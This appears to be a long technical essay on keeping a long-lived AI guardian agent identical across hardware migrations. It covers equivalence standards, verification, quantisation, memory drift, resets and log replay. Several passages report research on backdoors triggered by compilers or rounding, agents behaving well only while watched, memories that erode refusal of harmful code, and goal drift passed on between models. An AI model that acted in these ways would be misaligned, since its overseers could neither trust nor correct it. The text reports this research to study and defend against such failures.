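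The result also depends on the software library that divides a large matrix product among the circuits. Nvidia's library, cuBLAS, is closed-source. Yang and colleagues reconstructed how it divides the work on three generations of chip and wrote an open version in Triton, a language for GPU programs. On the newest chip, their version matched cuBLAS bit for bit on 110,753 of 110,813 random matrix sizes. For larger products it ran at 56 to 93 per cent of cuBLAS's speed, but it was often faster overall when they combined the product with the operation that follows it.

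The other 60 sizes exposed a bug in cuBLAS, which sometimes leaves out the last terms of a very long sum. For example, it returned 8,640 as the sum of 8,648 ones. PyTorch's usual matrix multiplication does not reach the faulty code, so few agents are likely to depend on the bug. If one did, its keepers would have to copy the bug to keep the agent's outputs the same.

Neither project has reproduced a complete model. Badash and colleagues left attention for later work, and Yang and colleagues covered it only in theory. Yang's group ran each comparison with cuBLAS on a single chip and did not test whether a new chip can reproduce an old one's results. Such tests need working original hardware, so the keepers would have to run them and store the results before the last old chip failed.

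### How far a large model can move today

It is now practical to move a small model between different kinds of machine and get bit-identical outputs. Keepers could probably do this with a model of Open-1B's size across Nvidia, Apple, x86 and ARM machines if they could accept a five- to sevenfold slowdown. ReproFuse gives bit-identical results across three generations of Nvidia chip for matrix products, which make up most of a network's computation, and it is faster than earlier methods.

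Nobody has shown bit-identical output across different machines at a useful speed for a model as large as today's leading ones. The largest model with evidence of this, GLM-4.5-Air, took more than ten minutes to write one sentence. None of these projects has shown a whole model giving the same bits on a GPU and on Google's or Amazon's AI chips, which large companies already use. A large network also has to be spread over many chips, so the program must fix the order in which it combines their partial results. Yuan and colleagues found that probabilities tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two. Gensyn solved this problem for 48 GPUs in training, but its method of combining results took 3.5 times as long as Nvidia's when all six servers were used.

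These look like problems of engineering effort and cost, since a network's calculation has a finite number of steps and its designers can specify each one. Each new port would follow the original rules directly, so the slowdown would not multiply from one migration to the next the way it does with stacked emulators. A guardian's makers could reasonably use five or even ten times the normal amount of computation to achieve that.

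The agent's makers would have to choose its arithmetic before training. If they choose whole numbers or a fixed order of operations, and store a large set of test inputs with the exact outputs, later keepers can treat a single wrong bit as a sign of trouble. The keepers would still need a proof or a very thorough test to cover inputs outside the set. If the makers instead use whatever arithmetic is fastest on the chips of the day, the keepers will have to reconstruct it later or accept an agent that sometimes chooses different words. If they accept that, they will also have to decide whether it still counts as the same agent.

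## When a reimplementation counts as the same agent

A company that moves its payroll program to a new computer can check the results against tax tables and contracts, but a learned agent has no such written rules. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern et al., 2024) describes specifying what a neural network should do as a difficult problem, "at most partially solved". It is much easier, according to the paper, to require a new network to match an old one, which then serves as the specification.

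Even then, somebody has to state exactly what the old network does. Jia and Rinard (2020) ran into this problem with image classifiers in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. PyTorch, the software they used, offered five implementations of one of the main operations, two for CPUs and three for GPUs, and these rounded differently. The weights didn't determine which of the five was correct, so Jia and Rinard treated them all as candidate definitions of the network.

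### Six standards

In this table, f is the original agent, g is the reimplementation and x is an input.

| Standard | Condition | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-identical outputs | g(x) equals f(x) in every bit, for every x | Compare hashes of the outputs |
| Outputs within a tolerance | g(x) and f(x) differ by at most ε, for every x | Prove a limit on the difference |
| Same decision on every input | The option with the highest score is the same, for every x | Prove that no input changes it |
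| Same decision on tested inputs | The same, for every x in a chosen set | Run both agents on the set |
| Same distribution of sampled outputs | f and g give each possible output nearly the same probability | Compare the probabilities, or many samples |
| Same goals | No agreed formula | Judge from conduct |

The order runs only roughly from strict to loose. Suppose the original gives "intervene" a score of 0.501 and "wait" a score of 0.499, and a port swaps the two numbers. Each score changes by only 0.002, but the decision reverses. Another port might lower a score of 0.9 to 0.6 without changing the decision. Keepers who care only about the decision would prefer the second port, but the first might do less harm if another system uses the scores.

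The distribution standard is for agents that choose their words partly at random. Two perfect copies of such an agent will write different texts unless they draw the same random numbers, so keepers have to compare the probabilities of outputs rather than the outputs themselves. One measure is the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the original chooses between two words 60:40 and the port 50:50, the total variation is 0.1. Another measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of P × ln(P/Q) over all possible outputs, where P is the original's probability and Q the port's. For the same example, it is about 0.02.

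The KL divergence between two agents adds up over a text. If it averages 0.00002 per token, which nobody would notice, it reaches 0.02 over 1,000 tokens. By this measure, the agents' complete answers differ as much as a 60:40 coin differs from a fair one.

Li, Song and Li (2026) argue in *SimCert* that requiring a copy to agree with the original on every input can be too strict, because a single unusual input is enough to fail it. Two compressed networks might both fail, although one disagrees with the original by more than ε on 0.5 per cent of inputs and the other on 10 per cent. They propose requiring agreement within ε on at least a chosen share of inputs. That seems sensible for many products, but a guardian's most important inputs are rare. If one report in a million concerns a real catastrophe, a copy could agree with the original on 99.999 per cent of reports and get every catastrophe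 wrong.

### Is there one right answer to copy?

The makers could declare one version of the program the reference implementation, whose outputs count as correct, and fix its arithmetic down to the last bit. Every input would then have one correct output, or one for each random seed, so a port would be either right or wrong. This choice is a convention, but it isn't arbitrary if the makers test and approve that same implementation, because all their evidence that the agent is safe then applies to the reference.

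The drawback of this standard is that a port can fail it by being more accurate. If the reference implementation rounds to 16 bits and the port rounds to 32, the port fails even though it is probably closer to what the weights define mathematically. Most of its differences from the reference would be harmless. The keepers could still accept such a port, but they would know that it differs from the agent the makers approved.

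Another view is that the agent is the network's mathematical function, calculated with real numbers and no rounding. Each machine that runs the network only approximates this function, so no machine's version has a special status. AI companies seem to think roughly this way when they run one model on several kinds of chip and call it by one name. A port would be faithful if it approximated the function at least as well as the old machine did.

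The exact function also has definite outputs. The weights are finite binary numbers, so a computer with enough time could multiply and add them exactly, and calculate functions such as exponentials to as many digits as needed to determine which token scores highest. Only an exact tie would need an extra rule. But the makers never ran the exact function. They trained the weights on a machine that rounded every step and tested the deployed network, so their tests are only indirect evidence of how the exact function would behave.

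Both views may seem too concerned with digits to the people the guardian protects. If it still has the goal of protecting them, and intervenes and holds back in the same kinds of case, they have little reason to care whether it words a warning differently. People can keep a promise even though they change a great deal over a lifetime. A standard based on goals and safety-relevant conduct would also let the keepers use any chip and repair harmless bugs, and it might still be usable if no one remembered how old chips rounded numbers.

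Nobody knows how to test for an agent's goals. Keepers can't confidently identify them from the weights, so they have to infer them from behavior, and agents with different goals can behave alike in every test. For example, an agent that protects people only while somebody is watching might pass the same tests as one that always protects them. The keepers could list the behavior that matters for safety, but nobody has a written specification complete enough to replace the original agent.

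Under a strict standard, a port must give the same bits as the original for every input. Such a port keeps all the original's dispositions, including any that nobody has identified. Seeming to have the same goals is not enough, because a port may still differ in ways that nobody has tested. The makers should therefore declare a reference implementation, and the keepers should judge a port by its conduct only when they can't reproduce the reference's outputs exactly.

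### Networks that change with the machine

Rounding usually makes little difference to a network's decisions, but someone can design a network whose answers depend on it. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, added a hidden calculation to a network that recognises handwritten digits. The calculation's rounded result depended on the number format or the order of addition, and it determined whether the network answered normally. One version got 98.11 per cent of test images right in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. Another version got 0.11 per cent right when a GPU processed one image at a time and 98.11 per cent when it processed ten together.

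They then tried eight verifiers, programs that try to prove that small changes to an image cannot change the network's answer. All eight missed both the hidden behaviour that depended on the number format and the hardest of the three versions that depended on the order of addition. These verifiers prove things about the exact function, so a proof can be correct without applying to the machine that runs the network. Ordinary testing could also have missed the hardest version, which behaved normally in all eight computing environments where the researchers ran it.

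Szász and colleagues think proofs about deployed networks are possible if the environment always gives the same result and the verifier exactly matches the environment's precision, rounding and order of operations. That is a good argument for a reference implementation. It also counts against treating the exact function as the agent, at least when the keepers don't fully trust whoever supplied the weights.

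These networks were built to misbehave, and the evidence about ordinary models is much milder. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) studies deep-learning compilers, which turn a network into a fast program for a particular chip. It distinguishes three grades of equivalence between the original network and the compiled one. Semantic equivalence requires exactly the same scores for every input. Decision equivalence requires only the same top choice for every input, and observable decision equivalence requires the same top choice only for the inputs that somebody has tried.

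The researchers compiled three image classifiers with three compilers, for an ordinary processor and for a GPU, and ran each of the 18 combinations on 100 random test images. The scores always changed, by less than a millionth, but no decision did. The compilers therefore failed the strictest grade and passed the loosest. We don't know whether they met the middle grade, because it covers every possible image and the test used only a sample.

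The researchers then searched for disagreements between the original and compiled versions of 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. They adjusted ordinary photographs until a model's top two scores were almost equal. For 31 of the models, they found images on which the compiled version decided differently. When they replaced part of such an image with random values, the two versions still disagreed at least 80 per cent of the time. Nobody had tampered with these models for the experiment. Ordinary users would rarely encounter such artificial images, but an enemy of the guardian might search for one.

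Chen and colleagues also built models that behaved normally until they were compiled. In the compiled versions, a pattern hidden in an image controlled the decision almost every time. On normal images, the compiled and uncompiled versions still agreed in at least 99.9 per cent of cases, and four detection tools found nothing suspicious in the uncompiled models. One model responded to the pattern under one combination of compiler and chip but ignored it under five others. Keepers who tested a port of such a model only on normal inputs would have approved it.

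An attacker would have to influence the weights before the makers froze them, so the best protection is careful control of training. A port that reproduces every bit of the original's arithmetic would also stop this particular attack, which depends on the two versions rounding differently.

### Proving that two networks agree

Tests cover only some inputs, so it would be better to prove that two networks agree on every input. Most research on this concerns networks made of ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If we fix which units pass on their number and which output zero, the network reduces to a linear formula, and linear formulas are easy to compare. But 100 units have up to 2¹⁰⁰ such combinations, or about 10³⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

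According to *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025), two such networks can be efficiently checked for equality if they have one hidden layer (a layer of units between input and output). With two or more hidden layers, the problem is coNP-complete. A disagreement is then easy to confirm given an input that reveals it, but every known method of ruling one out can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that checking for agreement within a tolerance is also coNP-complete, and Teuber and colleagues proved the same for agreement on decisions.

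A digital agent has a finite number of possible inputs, but too many for its keepers to try them all. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs that are 1,000 tokens long.

These are worst cases, and related networks can be easier to compare. Suppose one network multiplies its input by 2 and the other by 2.01, and the input lies between 0 and 1. A checker that analyses them separately finds outputs between 0 and 2 and between 0 and 2.01, so it can't rule out a difference of 2. Differential verification instead tracks the difference itself, which is 0.01 times the input and therefore never more than 0.01. It repeats this step layer by layer.

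Teuber and colleagues used it in a tool called VeryDiff, which they tried on small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, reading digits and classifying particles at CERN. In one set of collision-avoidance problems, VeryDiff proved agreement within a tolerance in 150 cases, while the best rival tool did so in 121. Following the difference did not help prove that the networks made the same decisions, so the researchers proposed a weaker condition, that the new network must agree whenever the original is sufficiently confident. VeryDiff proved this in 77 of the CERN cases, compared with 18 for a leading general verifier. But in some of these cases the guarantee applied only where the original was at least 99.99999 per cent confident.

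A confidence condition would suit a guardian's routine decisions better than its hardest ones, where the original may be unsure. The networks are also tiny compared with a guardian's. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers the related problem of comparing two runs of one network, and still uses benchmarks of this kind, such as digits and traffic signs. Checkers that model the rounding in a network's actual code are limited to even smaller networks, with an upper limit of 64 to 512 neurons according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025).

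Porting is a more promising case because the weights stay the same and only the program changes, so keepers can compare the two programs step by step. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) presents Emerge, a tool that does this for language models. Emerge runs both programs on the same input and looks for matching intermediate results. It then tries to establish a general rule, for example that two differently named operations always give the same result. A logic solver can prove the rule for simple operations, but Emerge relies on random tests for complicated ones.

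Emerge confirmed that programs were equivalent for models with up to 12 billion weights, taking between 11 and 350 seconds. It also detected 10 of 13 known bugs and found eight new ones. One of the new bugs was in vLLM, a popular program for running models. vLLM left out an adjustment that an early Qwen model should make to its calculation for very long texts, so the error appeared only above a certain length. A guardian's port with such a fault could pass thousands of short tests.

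Two of the three bugs that Emerge missed were in parts of the program that the test inputs never reached. By default, Emerge also treats intermediate values as matching if they agree to within about 1 per cent, so it can't show that outputs are bit-identical. It would still be good for finding mistakes in a port, and keepers with exact arithmetic could set the tolerance to zero.

### Equal scores and different answers

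Quantisation shows why a converted model's average score, the usual test among AI developers, isn't enough to show that it is the same agent. Quantising a network means storing its weights, and sometimes its intermediate results, in fewer bits, which saves memory and time. A guardian's keepers might have to do it if future chips supported only short number formats.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with their quantised versions on seven sets of questions. Average accuracy changed by at most 2 per cent, but up to 13.6 per cent of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. That figure excludes answers that changed from one wrong option to another.

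The flips nearly cancel because a model's wrong answers tend to have lower confidence and so change more often. In one test with 4-bit numbers, a model with 70 billion weights changed 5 per cent of its correct answers and 13.2 per cent of its incorrect ones. If it had answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, it would lose 30 right answers and change about 53 wrong ones. If half of those 53 became right, it would gain about 26 right answers. Its score would fall by only 0.4 points, although about 56 answers had flipped between right and wrong.

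Recent studies still find this effect. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports that quantising a model that judges which of two answers is better to 4 bits changed 6.37 per cent of its decisions. Its accuracy rose by only 0.07 points, because 94 decisions became wrong and 96 became right. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) reports that 8-bit conversions of image models changed 2.4 to 4.1 per cent of decisions while keeping the accuracy. These conversions use sample images to set their scales. Two conversions of the same model with different samples disagreed about as often, so keepers who archive a conversion method also need to archive the samples.

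The risk of a flip depends on how close the decision was. For the scoring models in *The Vulnerability Window*, quantisation acted much like random noise added to the gap between two scores. If the gap equals the noise's standard deviation, the decision flips about 16 per cent of the time. The rate falls to 2.3 per cent at twice that gap and 0.13 per cent at three times. A quantised guardian would therefore probably decide clear cases as before but decide some close ones differently.

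Some decisions would have flipped even without quantisation. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes comparing the flips caused by quantisation with those that a restart, a different batch size or a change of software causes in the same model. This is a fair comparison for an agent on ordinary hardware, but the keepers should also check the direction of the flips. Random flips go both ways. A conversion that flipped the same number of decisions, but always from "wait" to "intervene", would have changed the guardian's character.

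### Copies that cannot be bit-identical

In distillation, engineers train a new network, the student, to give the same outputs as an old one, the teacher. The student can have a different architecture and share no weights with the teacher. Training usually reduces the KL divergence between the two networks' output probabilities, so it aims directly at the distribution standard, but only for the inputs used in training. On other inputs, the student may generalise differently from the teacher.

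Distillation needs only the teacher's outputs, so it would work even if nobody still understood the old program. The keepers could use it as a last resort if the original still ran but was too slow or fragile to continue. They should then treat the student as a new agent that needs full testing.

Retraining a model on its original data reproduces the same weights, bit for bit, if the makers fixed how the arithmetic was done and recorded every setting, as Gensyn did for Open-1B. Otherwise it produces a related but different model. Ma and colleagues trained two models on the same examples in different orders, and the two often gave different answers.

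An analogue chip can give different answers to the same question at different times if the decision is close. Such chips can store each weight as a physical quantity, such as how easily a tiny component conducts electricity, and add numbers by letting currents flow together. This could use much less energy than digital arithmetic, but the components vary and the currents are noisy. Running the network 100 times and averaging the scores would reduce random noise to about a tenth of its original level. Averaging would not correct a component that consistently stores the wrong value, and the components also change as they age.

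An analogue port could at best meet the distribution standard, and the keepers would have to check repeatedly that it still did. For an agent meant to last thousands of years, the energy saved is probably not worth that.

### Standards for copying a brain

Researchers who hope to copy a human brain into a computer have the same problem in a harder form. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out a ladder of success criteria. The lowest levels are an inventory of the brain's parts, a complete scan and a database that combines them. These correspond to the guardian's archived weights and program, which its makers have from the start. The higher levels have looser counterparts:

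| Level for a brain | Criterion | Counterpart for a guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Produces typical brain activity, such as a waking state | Runs and gives sensible outputs |
| Species-generic | Shows the full range of human behaviour and learning | Is as capable as the original |
| Individual | Is more like the original brain than any other brain | Is closer to the original than a separately trained sibling is |
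| Social role | Can do a particular job; at the limit, acquaintances can't tell it from the original | Makes the same decisions on tested inputs |
| Personal identity | Is a continuation of the original person | Is the same agent |

Another level, between the last two, requires the copy to have the same kind of conscious experience. Sandberg and Bostrom mostly set these three levels aside because they consider them poorly understood and hard to test.

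The individual level is useful because it is a comparison and needs no absolute threshold. Keepers could measure how often a port disagrees with the original and how often a sibling does. If the port disagrees at least as often as the sibling, it has lost whatever made the original a particular agent. Passing this test is not enough, since a port can agree with the original more often than any sibling does and still decide some important cases differently.

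Sandberg and Bostrom use "emulation" more broadly than computer archivists do. In their strict definition, a simulation gives the same outputs as the original, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. An emulation must also follow the same internal rule from one state to the next, although the states may be relabelled. An exact port of a guardian is an emulation in this sense, while a distilled student is only a simulation. On inputs that nobody has tested, the port should behave as the original would because it follows the same steps, but the student may not.

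They concede that a brain probably can't meet the strict definition, because tiny differences can grow until two copies behave differently. A language model's text diverges in the same way after one token changes. They suggest a softer standard, in which the copy's errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, so the original might have done whatever the copy does. A guardian on ordinary GPUs has some noise, from batching for example, and its keepers could apply the softer standard. If its makers chose exact arithmetic, its only noise is deliberate sampling, so any difference that sampling doesn't explain is an error.

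Their plan also depends on what they call scale separation, which means that small details stop mattering above some level. A digital computer has it because the exact voltage in a wire makes no difference once the circuit has read it as a 0 or a 1. This lets one machine run another's program without copying its electronics. A network with ordinary rounding lacks this separation when two options are nearly tied, because a difference in the last digit can change which one is chosen.

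Nobody knows what level of detail a brain copy needs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) interviewed Koene, who took part in the workshop behind the roadmap, in *Randal A Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014). He objected that the roadmap concentrates on scanning the brain's structure. He thought it neglected how to work out from the outside what an unknown system does, and that choosing the level of detail depends on this. A guardian's makers can avoid the problem because they can write down every operation while they still have the original.

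## Memory and learning in an agent whose program is fixed

A language model's output depends on its weights and on the text it receives. A guardian with a memory would receive different text every year, because its program adds old notes and records to each new input. Its behaviour could therefore change even if its weights stayed the same. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) studies agents like this, in which the model stays fixed and all change comes from experiences that the agent stores and looks up later.

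An agent's memory can greatly change its behaviour. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent work through three rounds of ordinary programming tasks and summarise the strategies that had worked. Before this, the agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code. When given its own summaries, it refused 54.4 per cent, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

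The guardian's keepers can treat it as two parts. The first is its weights, program, standing instructions and rules of arithmetic, which should never change and which the keepers can check against the original's hashes. The second is its memory, which has to change because a guardian that forgot last year's inspections would be of little use. The keepers therefore have no original to compare the memory with, and even an entry with a valid signature may be false or make later decisions worse.

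### How much stored text changes conduct

Memories can affect unrelated decisions. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models professional tasks and a few notes about the user's private life. In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent has to choose between a quick and a comprehensive check before merging a large product catalogue. Notes about traits such as impatience or thrift moved 38 to 83 per cent of the critical settings to a worse value, against 5 to 12 per cent for neutral notes.

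These are worst cases, because the researchers refined their 105 scenarios to produce as much drift as possible. Some of the notes also shared words with the task. When the researchers swapped notes between scenarios to avoid this overlap, 85 per cent of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41 per cent in GPT-5.4.

Other experiments test whether an agent keeps its goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They gave each model a goal, such as maximising profit, and then showed it news and emails that favoured a competing goal, such as cutting emissions. All four drifted from their goal to some extent, though much less when the instructions stated it forcefully.

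*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, and almost all of them kept to their goal for 30 steps. The newer models then took over from an older one, GPT-4o-mini, that had already drifted. Given its record, two models that had previously kept to their goal continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. In a related test with a longer record, most models recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the shares bought for the old goal.

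The experiments were small, with ten runs per setting, but they point to a problem for migrations. A guardian takes its own record to each new machine, so a lapse on one machine could continue on the next even if the port is perfect. Comparing the old and new machines side by side would not reveal the lapse, because both would have it.

Reading and discussion can also change an agent's views. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), models answered a question, debated or read about the subject, and then answered again. After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5 changed its stated position on 54.7 per cent of moral and safety questions. Grok 4 changed 27.2 per cent of its political answers after reading. Their choices in practical tasks also shifted, by 40.6 and 23.3 per cent respectively. The safety questions were ones on which different models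 disagreed, so answers to clearer questions would probably change less. Some of the changes may have been reasonable, since an agent should respond to good arguments.

The evidence from ordinary work is milder. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, copied a model's context at various points in long coding sessions, asked the copy a few questions and then discarded it. In one session, 17 of 23 models answered in a noticeably different manner than after meaningless text of the same length. For example, a model might name a favourite programming language instead of saying it had no preferences. The change appeared early and did not build up steadily. In tests from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 changed a great deal and GPT-6 hardly at all. But the AI judges that scored the answers disagreed even about the direction of the average change across all 57 sessions, and a change of manner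 need not mean a change of goals.

### When a goal's concepts stop fitting the world

Finnveden and colleagues consider drift especially hard to handle when it comes from the concepts an agent's goal depends on, whose meaning can shift as the agent learns. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model of what exists. In his example, an agent that has learned classical physics aims to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it no longer has a clear way to tell which states satisfy its goal. A guardian could face a similar problem if people began copying their brains into computers and it had to decide whether the copies were among the humans it should protect.

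De Blanc suggests translating the goal. The agent looks for the mapping between its old and new models that best preserves what each predicts about actions and observations. He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end, but then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The mapping matches the new end cells with the old end cells, and the new second and fourth cells with the old second and third. It splits the new middle cell about equally between the old second and third. The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end.

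The same mapping would have preserved a different goal less accurately. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, the mapping would give that cell a value of 1 and the new middle cell a value of 0.503. The agent would then treat standing in the middle cell as about half a success, although its makers never decided that. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

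Makers could avoid the translation by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which keep their form when its theories change. De Blanc objects that the agent might then manipulate the readings instead of improving the world. A guardian's sensors would also change over the centuries. Freezing the guardian's weights gives some protection, because the concepts it learned in training stay in place, but the guardian would still read new definitions and store them in its memory.

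### Resets and fresh judges

The most direct remedy for drift is to clear the memory and restart the agent from its original files. Restoring the instructions alone may not be enough. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) gave an agent instructions to be careful, replaced them with instructions to be brief and decisive, and then let it build up memories. An AI judge's score for decisiveness rose from 2.0 to 7.0. When Tallam restored the original instructions but kept the memories, the score fell only to 5.4, so about two-thirds of the change remained. The test used five tasks and one family of models. A follow-up with two models did not establish whether the content of the memories mattered or whether any extra text would have had the same effect.

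Menon and colleagues found something similar when they changed the goal in the standing instructions partway through a run. Two of the models consistently kept pursuing the old goal, which still filled their record.

If the keepers also clear the memory, the model receives the same text as the original did. With repeatable arithmetic and the same random numbers, it must give the same answers. A full reset is therefore guaranteed to keep the agent unchanged, but it removes everything useful the agent has learned.

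*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in long data-analysis tasks. Partway through each task, the researchers cleared the agent's stored calculations but kept the conversation so far. This helped slightly when the agent had been getting most answers wrong and hurt substantially when it had been getting most of them right. Chance may explain part of the pattern, because the researchers grouped the tasks by their results in the run without the reset and then used that same run as the baseline.

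Finnveden and colleagues accept that an agent can't act competently if its keepers constantly reset it. They suggest letting experienced agents do the daily work and starting fresh copies of the original to judge important or unfamiliar cases. A fresh copy's values have had no chance to drift. But if the world had changed a lot, the copy would need to learn many facts before it could judge a case, and learning them might shift its values too.

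The way somebody presents a case can also affect the verdict. The keepers could therefore start several copies and give each the same evidence and arguments in a different order. If the copies disagree, the verdict depends on something that should not matter, and they can compare their reasoning. This multiplies the work and slows the decision, which would be a serious problem in an emergency.

Less-informed copies could also supervise better-informed ones, and raise the alarm if a decision breaks a rule that the original never wanted broken. But a good decision can sound terrible if the summary they are given omits one important fact. The supervisors would need either a strict definition of a fair summary or a high threshold for intervening, and a high threshold would let some real drift through.

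If the copies still can't agree, Finnveden and colleagues suggest choosing an option that is poor but not catastrophic, and keeping the agents away from similar material in future. In the extreme case, the institution would halt research in philosophy, or all technological and social change. A guardian could hardly protect people from a new weapon if it wasn't allowed to learn how the weapon worked. These methods also suppress changes the makers might have welcomed, such as a better understanding of their own values.

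A less drastic approach is to remove only the memories that caused a mistake. *MeClear* (2026) describes a system that looks for a small set of entries whose removal fixes a failed task. It recovered 80.5 per cent of the tasks, though in almost half of those it also removed some harmless entries. Removing one entry at a time failed in 40.5 per cent of cases, because two entries can support the same mistake, and removing only one of them then changes nothing. The keepers could use this method only after they knew a decision was wrong.

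Finnveden and colleagues add that frequent resets, and some kinds of testing, would raise severe ethical problems if anyone did them to human minds, and that AI systems might also have interests that matter morally. But what harms an AI system could be very different from what harms a person, and it may be possible to design agents that resets do not hurt. Finnveden and colleagues leave the ethical question open, partly because they also want to know what an unscrupulous institution could do.

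### Rebuilding the agent from its log

To move the guardian without losing its memory, the keepers can take a snapshot, a complete copy of its state at one moment. They can also keep an append-only log, a record in which the program can add entries but never change or delete them. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent whose only memory of its sessions is such a log. Each time the model runs, the program builds the model's input from the log. Rewinding the agent, or replacing old messages with a summary, changes that input but erases nothing from the log.

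If the keepers have a log of every input, they can use deterministic replay. They start the original program on a new machine and feed it the recorded inputs in order until it reaches the old machine's state.

A toy guardian keeps a running total and a list of notes, and it rounds to three significant digits. For each laboratory report, it adds the first reading to the total, rounds, adds the second and rounds again. If the total reaches 1,010, it writes a note to inspect the laboratory, and it refuses permits to any laboratory with such a note. The right-hand column shows a new machine that adds the two readings together before adding them to the total.

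| Input in the log | Original machine | New machine with a different order |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of 600 and 396 | total 996 | total 996 |
| Readings of 2 and 2 | total 1,000 | total 1,000 |
| Readings of 4 and 4 | total 1,000 | total 1,010, writes the note |
| Request for a permit | grants it | refuses it |
| Report on the permitted work | files it | receives a report on work it refused to allow |

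Deterministic replay needs bit-identical arithmetic. A new machine with the original's arithmetic would reproduce the middle column exactly. The other machine goes wrong at the third input, and by the fifth the log no longer makes sense for it, because the logged inputs were the outside world's responses to the original's decisions. A language model replayed in 16-bit arithmetic on a different chip would probably go wrong within its first few pages of text, since changing the chip changes at least one token in most long answers.

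The log also has to include everything else that could vary, such as clock readings, random numbers and the replies of outside tools. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a system that separately records the order of events, because the same events could validly have occurred in several orders.

If the arithmetic is not reproducible, the program can record the model's answers and reuse them during replay, as *The Log is the Agent* (2026) proposes. In a strict mode, its system runs the surrounding program again and stops at the first event that differs from the record, so a routine that reads the current time would fail. Replay can restore the guardian's memory on any machine. But because the model's answers come from the log, a successful replay doesn't show that the new machine would have produced the same answers.

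If a new machine runs ten times as fast as the guardian did in service, replaying all the inputs from 1,000 years takes 100 years. With a snapshot from the start of each year, 1,000 such machines could each replay one year in 36.5 days and check that the result matches the next snapshot bit for bit. If one didn't match, the keepers would also know which year to investigate. Exact replay also reproduces any drift, so it can confirm that the guardian was moved intact but not that it still has its original goals.

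### Summarising centuries of records

An agent that adds a million tokens a day to its log will have 365 billion after 1,000 years. As plain text, that would take only about 1.5 terabytes, so the keepers would have little reason to delete it. But a model with a context window of a million tokens could read less than three millionths of the log at a time. Something has to choose which parts the model reads, and that choice affects every decision the agent makes.

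The usual solution is to summarise old records. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an agent's memory gradually drifts from the facts if it keeps summarising its own summaries. If each rewrite loses 2 per cent of the remaining important details, only about 13 per cent are left after 100 rewrites. The paper recommends regularly correcting the working memory against a record that nobody can change. For a guardian, each new summary should start from the full log, just as each new emulator should start from the original description. This requires rereading a very long log, but the keepers could divide the work among many copies.

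Summaries can also change the meaning of a record. In the memory systems that Dabas and colleagues tested, storage often removed the personal context of a preference and left a general instruction. Similarly, a note that the guardian suspended inspections during one flood might become a rule to suspend them in every emergency. Summarising does not reliably remove drift either. Ding and colleagues examined 169 points at which a coding tool had condensed its own history and found that, on average, the model's manner hardly changed.

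The makers should therefore include the method of summarising in the frozen program, and test the agent with it. If later keepers decide what the guardian should forget, they are changing the agent even if every weight stays the same. Before adopting a shorter memory, the keepers could give the same cases to two copies, one with the old memory and one with the new, and examine every decision that differs.

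Years of video and other sensor data would take far more space than text, so the keepers might have to discard some of the recordings. If they keep only the guardian's descriptions of what it saw, nobody will be able to replay those years or check whether the descriptions were right.

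## Carrying out a migration and limiting error over many

Over thousands of years, the guardian's keepers would have to move it to new hardware or software hundreds of times. They could adapt the procedure engineers already use to replace critical software, which catches most mistakes before they do harm.

### One migration in order

1. **Freeze the reference copy.** The keepers check the archived weights, program and arithmetic rules against the original hashes and take a snapshot of the guardian's memory. Nobody alters these copies during the migration.
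2. **Build the new version.** Two teams build it from the original source, using the archived tools and build checks.
3. **Compare on recorded inputs.** The keepers run the reference and the new version on stored cases, including every emergency in the log, and trace each difference to its cause.
4. **Run both in parallel.** The new version receives the same live reports as the old one, but its orders go to a file and not to any machinery. Engineers call this shadow running.
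5. **Hand over in stages.** The new version takes charge of a few routine matters, then of more. Only one version is in charge of any matter at a time, because two guardians could give contradictory orders.
6. **Keep the old machine for rollback.** It goes on receiving reports, so it can take over again if the new version goes wrong.

In the parallel run, as in replay, once the two versions decide a case differently, later reports show the results of only the old version's decision. The keepers should therefore record each disagreement and then copy the old version's memory to the new one before the next case. After the handover, they would copy the new version's memory to the old one. A faulty new version could then put false notes into the old one's memory, so the keepers also need the snapshot from before the handover.

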